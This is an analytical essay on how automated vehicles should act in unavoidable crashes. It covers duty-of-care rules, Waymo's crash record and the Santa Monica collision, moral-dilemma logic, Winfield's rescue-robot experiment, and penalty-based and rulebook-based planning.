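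Basl and Behrends describe a similar case with cars. An empty car is out of control and will hit five pedestrians unless another car, with a passenger inside, drives into it. Kamm's principle seems to forbid the second car from doing so, because the crash that kills its passenger is only a means of stopping the empty car. A company could discuss whether it agrees before deciding what its cars may do to protect strangers.

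Keeling's distinction answers the objection as it applies to the criterion. He may concede more than he needs to, since the planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues combines learned predictions with a written formula and does not need outcomes to be certain. The objection is stronger against end-to-end systems, which have no such formula.

### The ethics of ordinary driving

Himmelreich thinks ordinary traffic situations deserve more attention than they get. His examples include turning left across oncoming traffic and approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view of the pavement. Human drivers handle these situations intuitively. "Slow down if someone might cross" is good advice for a person, but software has to turn it into an exact speed, which depends on the time of day, the neighbourhood and whether another car is close behind.

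Copying human drivers does not solve this. Himmelreich cites studies finding that drivers' willingness to give way varies with a pedestrian's age, race and income, so a car that learned from human drivers could learn the same bias. Pedestrians may also behave differently around automated cars, for instance by stepping into the road because they know the car will stop.

Liability costs could also distort how cars drive. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

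Small decisions of this kind also have large effects because every car with the same software makes them the same way. The statistical trolley illustrates this with a car's position in its lane, but it is also true of speed. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 km/h removes the dilemma in the street example but adds 18 seconds to every kilometre. Someone has to decide on which streets the extra safety justifies the delay, and surveys about whether to kill one person or five don't help with that decision.

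Researchers have been slow to address this. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) finds that existing guidelines cover safety-critical events but omit many of the difficult decisions in everyday driving, such as whether to overtake a cyclist. A related article, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, considers how to test cars for common sense. We presume that people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to behave well in new situations, but we probably should not presume the same of cars.

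Himmelreich's argument about ordinary driving is a good one, but it concerns priorities. It gives researchers a reason to spend less time on trolley cases without showing that they learn nothing from them. Keeling notes that both sides are asking which values should guide a car's decisions. (Himmelreich also argues that this calls for a political compromise, whatever the right moral answer is.)

### The duty of care that a good driver owes

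Critics of trolley cases still have to say what a car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. Smith suggested giving it a few simple, weighted rules, such as to slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles and stay in lane. Smith also suggested accepting that these rules will sometimes fail. A more developed proposal starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

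*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, states one interpretation of this duty mathematically. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, requires a car to keep certain distances from others and to respond properly when someone comes too close. If every driver followed the rules, there should be no collisions. The rules do not require extreme caution, since a car that never affected anyone else could hardly change lanes in heavy traffic.

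*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) lists rules for autonomous cars, one of which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rule leaves open what the car should do when it cannot. The engineer Chris Gerdes discusses this gap in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with Ford. He thinks it is fair for manufacturers to say they do not program cars for trolley problems, but also fair for the public to ask what the cars would do in one.

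D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the answer that Gerdes helped to develop. They regard traffic law, together with court decisions, as a social contract that already contains society's ethical judgments about driving. From it they derive principles in order of priority:

- The car must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
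- The car may break a traffic rule if that is necessary to avoid an imminent collision and does not breach its duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise, the car follows the traffic rules. Where they call for judgment, it may help traffic to flow as long as the risk is reasonable.

The second principle is based on the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. A Texas court, for example, held that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

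To apply these principles, the planning software uses a minimum distance, or envelope, that the car must keep from other road users. The envelope depends on factors such as speed and road conditions. A pedestrian who steps into the car's path becomes the "imminent hazard". The car must do all it can to avoid the pedestrian, but may not bring anyone else inside the envelope to do so. On a two-lane road with a double yellow line, it may cross the line if the other lane is empty. If another vehicle is coming, it must brake in its own lane, even if it will hit the pedestrian.

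In the street example, the car would brake in a straight line. Steering left would endanger the cyclist, and steering right would cause a second collision, with the wall. D'Amato and colleagues say that a car facing one collision should not deliberately create another. Taken literally, this principle would also forbid a car from hitting an empty parked vehicle to spare a pedestrian, even though the German commission's rule 7 would require the car to do so.

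Gerdes gives several reasons for preferring this to a calculation of harm. People who follow the rules can expect that no car will swerve into them to save somebody else. The car does not have to predict how badly each possible crash would injure each person, a prediction he considers practically impossible. A manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability. The first reason is the most persuasive, and it resembles the German commission's protection of uninvolved people.

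The proposal still gives an answer to the trolley problem, and trolley cases can test that answer. Suppose a car cannot stop before hitting five people and can steer around them only by hitting one other person. Under the first principle, the car must brake and hit the five. Foot and Thomson both thought that a driver in that position may steer towards the one. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's article in support of their view, but in it she allowed even a bystander to turn the trolley. They may still be right that cars should keep to their lane, for instance because software often misjudges the danger, but they would need to argue for it. Keeling has this kind of use for trolley cases in mind.

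The proposal also relies on an idea about fault that does not always apply. Gerdes argues that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it. But D'Amato and colleagues define the imminent hazard by who is in the car's way, and they accept that the car's own failure can put somebody there. If the car notices a pedestrian on a zebra crossing too late, she has done nothing wrong, yet it will still brake straight towards her. The remaining reason for the rule is to keep a crash from spreading to people who were not already involved. With the risks in the street example, following the rule causes about seven more serious injuries in every hundred cases than steering into the wall.

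## How often such cases arise and whether a machine can recognise them

The choice of rule for a car matters more if dilemma cases are common, but nobody seems to have published a count. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gave a general reason to expect some, though it doesn't show whether there are many. Automated cars will occasionally crash even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly, and a car, unlike a train, can often choose between several paths just before a crash.

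### Why forced choices are hard to count

FMCSA's *People Table 34. Drivers of Passenger Vehicles in Fatal Crashes*, from the US agency that regulates lorries and buses, lists driver-related factors for 39,173 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes in 2019. Speeding is the most common, at 16.6%. The table has entries for police chases and burst tyres, but none for a driver who had to choose between victims. Such a driver might be counted under "overcorrecting", which has 1,407 drivers, or among the 18,250 (46.6%) with no recorded factor.

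The VVM Project's *Criticality Analysis within GIDAS* searched 12,997 urban crashes in Germany's largest in-depth accident database for 166 factors that make traffic more dangerous. But finding one of these factors in a crash doesn't show that there was a forced choice. To establish that, an analyst must know which other paths the car could have taken and whom it would have hit on each, and the physical evidence is mostly about the path it took.

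Accident databases also leave out accidents that somebody avoided, as the German insurers' association (GDV) notes in *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). This gap is large for dilemma cases. Even the most dangerous option in the street example has a total risk of 0.31, so about seven in ten such cases would end without a serious injury, and many of those would leave no record.

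The logs of automated cars would be a better source, because engineers could use them to work out the likely outcome of each alternative. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2022) did something similar on a small scale in *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*, using crash data to model three risky situations and determine what an automated car could do in each. They concluded that such a car may have options a human driver lacks, and that people with different ethical theories can disagree less once they know the real consequences. These findings help designers, but three modelled situations cannot show how often such cases arise.

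### What Waymo's safety record shows

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

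| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own cars use, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

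The company calculated these figures itself, but other researchers can check them because the crash reports are public. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study which found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were in far fewer injury crashes with Waymos than they would have been with human drivers. This is evidence against the worry that automated cars will protect their passengers at the expense of everyone else. But crash totals don't measure whether a car shifted risk from one person to another in any particular manoeuvre.

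Waymo's crash comparisons also omit some of the crashes that would matter most here. Police records of human crashes leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi swerved around a pedestrian and forced a cyclist into a lorry, the comparison would not include that crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a real crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped for, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

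Still, the record allows a rough upper estimate. Suppose that all three serious crashes came from dilemma cases, each with a total risk of 0.27, like steering left in the street example. There would then have been about

3 / 0.27 ≈ 11

dilemma cases in 271 million miles, or one in every 25 million. The true rate is probably lower, because serious crashes often involve no such choice. In September 2025, for instance, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown in front of another car and died. On the other hand, three crashes are so few that the underlying rate could be nearly three times as high.

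Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove all of them, even one dilemma case in 25 million miles would mean about 120,000 cases a year. With the risks in the street example, braking in the lane would then cause about 8,500 more serious injuries a year than steering into the wall. Waymo's record is compatible with a figure of that size and also with one close to zero.

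### Avoiding one collision and causing another

Crash reports more often describe a milder case, in which a driver or a car avoids one collision and contributes to another. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Braking for someone in front puts the people behind at slight risk, but the driver behind can remove nearly all of that risk by keeping a safe distance.

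One of the 78 crashes involved an animal. In Phoenix in December 2025, a dog entered the road, the Waymo braked and moved into the right lane, and another vehicle rear-ended it. Understanding AI thinks the Waymo may have braked suddenly and surprised the other driver. The German ethics commission's rule 7 puts people before animals, so it might have required the car to hit the dog. But to apply the rule, the car would have had to recognise the animal and predict that the driver behind would fail to stop.

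Pedestrians and cyclists can also misjudge a car that stops. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes three events, some of them simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo that had just slowed and stopped, perhaps unexpectedly.

In 2018 a human driver caused a more serious crash by swerving. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who saw a car on his left move towards his lane. He took control and steered quickly into the lane on his right. A motorcyclist behind him had just moved into that lane to pass him, and the Waymo's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

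The driver did not choose to hit the motorcyclist, whom he had not seen. He probably also had a safer option. In a simulation run by Waymo, the company's software slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and hit nobody. Waymo was testing its own software, but the result is plausible because the system tracks traffic on all sides at once. Better perception can remove an apparent dilemma by revealing a way out. Where there is no way out, it creates one, because a car that has detected the motorcyclist can no longer hit the rider unknowingly.

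### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road in front of that car, from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, which had just dropped off a passenger and was empty, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner, and she had minor injuries.

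According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Local police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, SMDP reported in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

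The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency planned to examine whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby. It also planned to examine how the system behaves around school zones, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the collision. In September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

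In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman criticises how companies describe such crashes. He argues that a crash may be physically unavoidable once a child appears but avoidable a few seconds earlier, when the car is choosing its speed. A child stepping out between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event, so a careful driver would slow down before seeing one. Waymo's comparison starts too late to account for that earlier slowing.

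The published speeds support him. When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, the square of its speed falls by 2ad, whatever speed it started from. The Waymo went from 17 mph to at most 6 mph, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

A slower car also covers less ground during any delay before braking. A Waymo travelling at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before it. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added less than two seconds per 100 metres, and the car was carrying no passengers.

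Waymo's imaginary human, despite slower reactions, could also have stopped in time from just under 13 mph. This assumes that the Waymo took 0.2 s to react and that both it and the human braked at 8 m/s², as in the street example.

Koopman admits he does not know whether the Waymo had already slowed because of the school. It was well below the speed limit, which might suggest caution, but it had just turned a corner and may just have been accelerating. This was not a dilemma case, because braking put nobody else at serious risk. The main question is how fast the car should have been going.

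### How the reference driver works

The attentive human in Waymo's comparison is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". No real driver watches the road all the time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), before Waymo puts cars on the road without a human driver, it tests its software in many scenarios, mostly simulated, in which somebody else does something surprising. The software must do at least as well as the model across each group of scenarios.

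The model has two main parts. One sets the driver's response time, based on how surprising the situation is, and the other sets the manoeuvre. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that when the driver brakes, the deceleration rises at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. Waymo also simulates the driver swerving left and right, and uses the best of the three results. That makes the model a demanding standard, because a real driver has to pick a direction without knowing how it will turn out. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

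Koopman objects that the model covers only the response to a conflict, so a car can approach too fast and still match it perfectly. Some other standards cover more than the response. The driver in a United Nations model, for instance, has to perceive risk in time to count as "careful". Waymo's scenarios also leave out sensor failures, which the company tests by other methods, and conflicts that its own car starts.

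In dilemma cases, what counts as "best" depends on the measure used. In the street example, the reference driver would steer into the wall under the least-harm rule and towards the cyclist under maximin. Somebody has to choose the measure before the model can serve as a standard, so we cannot use the model to decide which measure is right. Also, the software is required to do well only across groups of scenarios, so it could handle a rare dilemma badly and still pass.

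The tests by Kusano and colleagues cannot fill the gap in the crash databases either, because their scenarios are not weighted by how often each occurs on the road. The researchers designed the tests to check the software's abilities, not to predict a crash rate.

### What a car can know in time

In the street example, the car has two thirds of a second, which is long enough for a computer to respond. *REACT* (2025) describes a collision-avoidance system that responds within about 35 to 50 milliseconds on hardware that a car can carry. At that rate, it could reassess the situation more than ten times before impact. Speed matters less than whether the car interprets the situation correctly and acts on it.

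Some recent systems do badly at this. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested six research models that produce driving plans directly from camera images. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real street scenes, at a point the test vehicle would reach in half a second to two seconds, then compared each model's plan with its plan for the original scene. The inserted objects were easy to see, and an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the images.

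The models reacted weakly. When they failed to avoid a collision, four of the six reduced their speed at impact by less than 2 km/h on average. The best result for any model came with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, and even then 62% of the plans were unsafe. Excluding scenes where hard braking could not have prevented the collision made little difference. Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan, and they often mentioned the pedestrian but drove on anyway.

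These were research models, and the test scored a single four-second plan, whereas a car on the road keeps replanning. Waymo's braking in Santa Monica shows that a commercial system can do much better. The weakness may also be easy to correct, since one of the models braked hard after brief extra training on edited scenes. But a car that recognises a pedestrian and drives on will fail in the street example under any ethical rule.

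Self-driving cars can also fail to detect where a person is after a collision. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. In Arizona in November 2025, a Waymo made the opposite mistake of staying still. A teenager got out while it was moving, and it stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. To choose correctly between moving and staying still, each car needed to detect where the person was.

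Predicting injuries is harder than detecting people. A model trained on crash records, as in *Autonomous Vehicle Cost Prediction Based Decision Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions*, can estimate how severe the injuries from each option would be. Such estimates can help when the options differ greatly. In the street example, however, maximin steers towards the cyclist only because his risk is 0.20 and the passenger's risk from hitting the wall is 0.22. Researchers would need about 6,500 crashes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in real outcomes with a standard statistical test. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes of all kinds in 271 million miles.

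Companies publish little about how reliably their systems tell a child from an adult, and not every rule requires that ability. The proposed rules differ widely in what a car has to know:

| Rule | What the car must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Where other road users are and how fast they are moving | Objects hidden from the sensors |
| Put people before animals | Which of them is in the road, and whether avoiding an animal endangers a person | Predicting what other drivers will do |
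| Do not sacrifice uninvolved people | Who was in danger before the car turned | Deciding how much added risk counts |
| Discount risk to whoever caused the danger | Who had priority, and why a person broke the rules | Motives, such as running for one's life |
| Least harm | How many people each option endangers, and how badly | People hidden inside other vehicles, and uncertain injury estimates |
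| Maximin | The risk to the worst-placed person under each option | Small errors that change the answer |
| Spare the young or people of high status | Age or social position | Status is mostly invisible, and German and EU law forbid the weighting |

Braking in the lane requires the least information, which supports the rule that Gerdes and his colleagues propose, even where the pedestrian has done nothing wrong. This argument is strongest when the options seem about equally harmful, because there is then little reason to trust the car's ranking of them. But if the car could detect that braking would probably kill a pedestrian, while steering into an empty parked car would at worst bruise its own passenger, even a crude injury estimate would be enough to justify steering.

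## What a constraint system does when its constraints cannot all be met

Even a car that correctly detects everyone around it needs instructions for when its rules exclude every action. Philosophers have debated the human version of this problem since the 1960s, asking what follows when a person has two duties and can perform only one.

### Two duties and a contradiction

Suppose a lifeguard ought to save each of two swimmers but can reach only one in time. Let A stand for saving the first swimmer and B for saving the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an argument that turns this situation into a contradiction:

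1. She ought to do A.
2. She ought to do B.
3. She cannot do both A and B.
4. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
5. If someone ought to do something, she can do it ("ought" implies "can").
6. So she ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. But it is not true that she ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 5).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines must be false.

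Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist, such as Michael Zimmerman, deny that lines 1 and 2 are both true. They think the lifeguard has only one duty, to save one swimmer or the other. Similarly, a donor who can afford to support only one charity does nothing wrong by leaving out the rest. This answer is harder to accept when every option is forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. It sounds wrong to say that she has a duty to give up one child or the other. A car in a dilemma case is closer to the mother's position than to the donor's, because its main rule is a prohibition that every option breaks or risks breaking.

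Bernard Williams rejected line 4 in his essay *Ethical Consistency* (1965). Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, quotes him as reasoning that people in such a conflict think they ought to do each of the two things, each of which is possible on its own, but do not think they ought to do both. Bas van Fraassen also rejected line 4, while E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected line 5.

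Completely dropping line 4 goes too far, as an example from the philosopher John Horty shows. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform the alternative service, but that follows only if his two duties combine. Beirlaen therefore proposes that duties combine whenever it is possible to fulfil both, as it is for Smith but not for the lifeguard.

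Horty's approach develops van Fraassen's. It collects duties into the largest groups that someone can fulfil together. Both of Smith's duties fall into one group, while each of the lifeguard's two duties forms its own. *Reasons as Defaults*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a later book by Horty, describes two ways to work out from these groups what someone ought to do. The more permissive way accepts whatever at least one group supports, so the lifeguard ought to save the first swimmer and ought to save the second. The more cautious way accepts only what every group supports, so she ought to save one or the other.

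Giving up agglomeration does not remove every contradiction. Saving the first swimmer means not saving the second, so a duty to save the first seems to imply a duty not to save the second. The lifeguard then ought to save the second swimmer and also ought not to. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply by denying that a duty extends to everything that fulfilling it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that principle as harder to give up than agglomeration.

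Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that dilemmas are real but do not show a set of rules to be inconsistent. She called rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Never injure anyone" is consistent in this sense, since a world without unavoidable accidents is possible. But this does little to settle what a car should do when it is about to hit somebody. According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus also thought that a moral code should contain a second-order principle that people should avoid situations in which their duties conflict. A car could follow this principle by, for example, slowing down before it reaches a row of parked vans.

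### What the injured person is owed

Williams and Marcus drew on the feelings that remain after such a choice. Whichever swimmer the lifeguard leaves, she will probably feel guilty, and most of us would think less of her if she felt nothing. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then she did wrong whatever she chose. Opponents reply that regret may be appropriate instead. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain but has not wronged him. The reply succeeds, because calling the lifeguard's feeling guilt already assumes that she did wrong.

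But people can owe something even when they have done nothing wrong. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. Terrance McConnell described a driver, Bill, who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sledge slides under Bill's car. Bill had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming. If he said that he therefore owed the parents no apology, he might be right that he was not at fault, but his response would still seem badly lacking.

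When a car hits someone, the company that runs it can explain what happened and compensate that person. Even if there were a good argument for steering towards a cyclist, someone would still have to decide who should pay his hospital bills. It helps if the software records which constraints it broke and by how much. Without that record, the company may be unable to tell the cyclist whether the software accounted for the danger to him or never detected him.

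### A robot with two people to rescue

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put a robot in much the same position as the lifeguard. The robot, called A after Asimov, was a small wheeled model known as an e-puck. It moved around a 220 by 180 cm arena containing a virtual hole 60 cm square. Other e-pucks, H and H2, stood in for people. They could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

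Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for A and for the others. Winfield and colleagues explain the principle with a simpler case in which a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
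|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person. In the table, that move is ahead right, which causes a low-speed collision that keeps the person out of the hole.

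On its own, A always avoided the hole. When another robot, H, headed for the hole, A left its route, intercepted H and turned it away every time. In the last trial, H and a third robot, H2, both headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%, which corresponds to 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none.

In one of the failures, A tried to reach both robots at once, missed both, then turned round and continued to its own goal. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, says that a run in which A rescued neither robot contained "really great dithering". The successes depended on slight chance variations in where and when H and H2 started. Because of these, the software sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A set off towards it.

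The scores in the table help to explain the difficulty. Suppose that rescuing H leaves the two robots with dangers of 4 and 10, rescuing H2 leaves them with 10 and 4, and heading between them leaves both with 10. The totals are 14, 14 and 20, so the least-harm rule prefers either rescue to none but cannot choose between the two rescues. Maximin does worse. The worst-placed robot has a danger of 10 in all three cases, so maximin treats saving one as no better than saving neither. (Leben's later version, leximin, avoids that mistake.)

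After breaking the tie, a robot also has to commit to its choice and change course only if the other rescue becomes clearly easier. A's software started its assessment afresh every half second. A robot that did this with a duty to save "one or the other" could head for H, recalculate, head for H2, and save neither.

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule that would let A choose, but deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide that A should rescue, say, younger people first, but a weaker reason to leave out a coin toss. Tossing a coin and keeping to the result does not rank the people in danger, and anyone who thinks one rescue is better than none should prefer it to dithering. Since A always succeeded when only one robot was in danger, committing to one of the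 two would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures.

After A had turned one robot away, its calculations still included the danger to the other, so it went back if there was time. A program that deleted the second duty when it chose the first would not have made the three double rescues.

*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes a later version that used humanoid robots and prevented harm in four experiments. A second humanoid stood in for a single person, so the experiments did not include a choice between two people.

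### Turning hard constraints into penalties

Suppose the car in the street example has three rules: keep the cyclist's risk of serious injury at or below 0.05, stay in lane, and keep the pedestrian's risk at or below 0.05. Each option breaks at least one of them:

| Option | Cyclist's risk above the limit | Leaves the lane | Pedestrian's risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0 | No | 0.25 |
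| B: steer left | 0.15 | Yes | 0 |
| C: steer right into a wall | 0 | Yes | 0 |

Software that treats all three rules as hard constraints finds no option that satisfies them all and reports that the problem is infeasible. The car keeps moving while this happens, so the designers need to provide a fallback action.

Horty's groups already narrow the choice. The car can satisfy the cyclist rule and the lane rule by braking, or the cyclist rule and the pedestrian rule by steering into the wall. Both groups contain the cyclist rule, so the cautious method rules out steering left and leaves a choice between braking and steering into the wall.

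Engineers usually deal with infeasibility by adding slack variables, which measure how far an option breaks each rule. A hard constraint has the form g(a) ≤ 0, where a is the action. With a slack variable s, which cannot be negative, it becomes g(a) ≤ s. If J(a) is the ordinary cost of an action, such as delay or discomfort, the planner then looks for the action with the smallest value of

J(a) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

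where each weight w determines how much breaking that rule costs. There is now always an answer, but every hard constraint has become a soft one.

If the weights are too low, the car may break rules that it could have kept. Suppose one route past a cyclist respects the limit but scores 10 on the planner's ordinary objective, where lower is better, while a quicker route scores 4 and exceeds the limit by 0.03 (invented figures). The planner chooses the route that respects the limit only if 0.03w is more than 6, so the weight w must be above 200. Designers therefore tend to use large weights, so that the car breaks a rule only when it has no alternative.

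In the street example, let w_C, w_L and w_P be the weights on the cyclist, lane and pedestrian rules, and suppose leaving the lane counts as a violation of 1. Counting only rule violations, the penalty is 0.25w_P for braking, 0.15w_C + w_L for steering left, and w_L for steering into the wall. The car never steers left, because steering into the wall always has a lower penalty. It steers into the wall if w_P is more than four times w_L, and brakes if w_P is less.

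None of the three rules covers the passenger, so the 0.22 risk from hitting the wall doesn't affect this calculation. A fourth rule could limit the passenger's risk to 0.05 as well. If the three limits on people's risks then have equal weight and the lane rule has almost none, the excesses are 0.25 for braking, 0.15 for steering left and 0.17 for the wall. The car therefore steers left, which it would never do under the original three rules. The least-harm rule would still pick the wall, because it includes the risks below 0.05 that these limits ignore.

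In 2015, Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton discussed which duties an autonomous car should treat as constraints and which as costs. They compared constraints to the rules of deontological ethics, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and costs to consequentialism, which weighs results. Avoiding collisions with people fits as a constraint. Traffic laws are less clear, because careful drivers cross a solid line to get around an obstruction, and a car that treated the line as a hard constraint could get stuck. But when every action would injure someone, the car has to break even its constraints about people, so its designers still need to specify which violations are worse.

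### Ranking the rules

Designers can rank the rules instead of weighing them against each other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. The method uses no concept of infeasibility, because when every outcome is terrible a car "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

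A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single list from highest to lowest, this is the same as lexical priority, in which a lower rule counts only among options that do equally well on all higher rules. Minimum-violation planning then searches the possible paths for the one that ranks best in this order.

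The scores determine how the car breaks a rule when it has to. If a speed-limit rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that must exceed 45 km/h gets the same score however long it stays above the limit. Censi and colleagues would instead score the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone at least slows down as much as possible.

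Scores also let the planner compare two violations of the same rule, which ranking alone cannot do. A rule against injuring people can conflict with itself, as it does when a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and ranking that rule above or below others doesn't settle which one to hit. But the formula for the score then contains the ethical decision. For example, a formula that adds up the energy transferred to everyone gives no weight to how the harm is distributed.

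Censi and colleagues show how the ranking of rules affects which path a car takes when it finds an obstacle on its route. One path ends at the obstacle, one squeezes past it within the lane, and two go round it with more room but cross the lane boundary. The top rule is to avoid being blocked. If staying in lane comes second, the car squeezes past. If keeping clear of obstacles comes second, it takes the shorter of the two paths that leave the lane. The ranking can also leave the order of those two rules open, so that the engineers who build the planner can choose.

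Censi and colleagues also proved that certain changes to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already contains. These changes are ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore fix the most important rules and let manufacturers add their own below them. Censi and colleagues think national regulation should ideally set the priorities.

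In the street example, suppose the cyclist rule comes first. It rules out steering left but allows braking or steering into the wall. If the lane rule comes second, the car brakes. If the pedestrian rule comes second, it steers into the wall. Wherever the cyclist rule ranks, the car brakes if the lane rule is above the pedestrian rule and steers into the wall if it is below, so three of the six possible rankings lead to each outcome.

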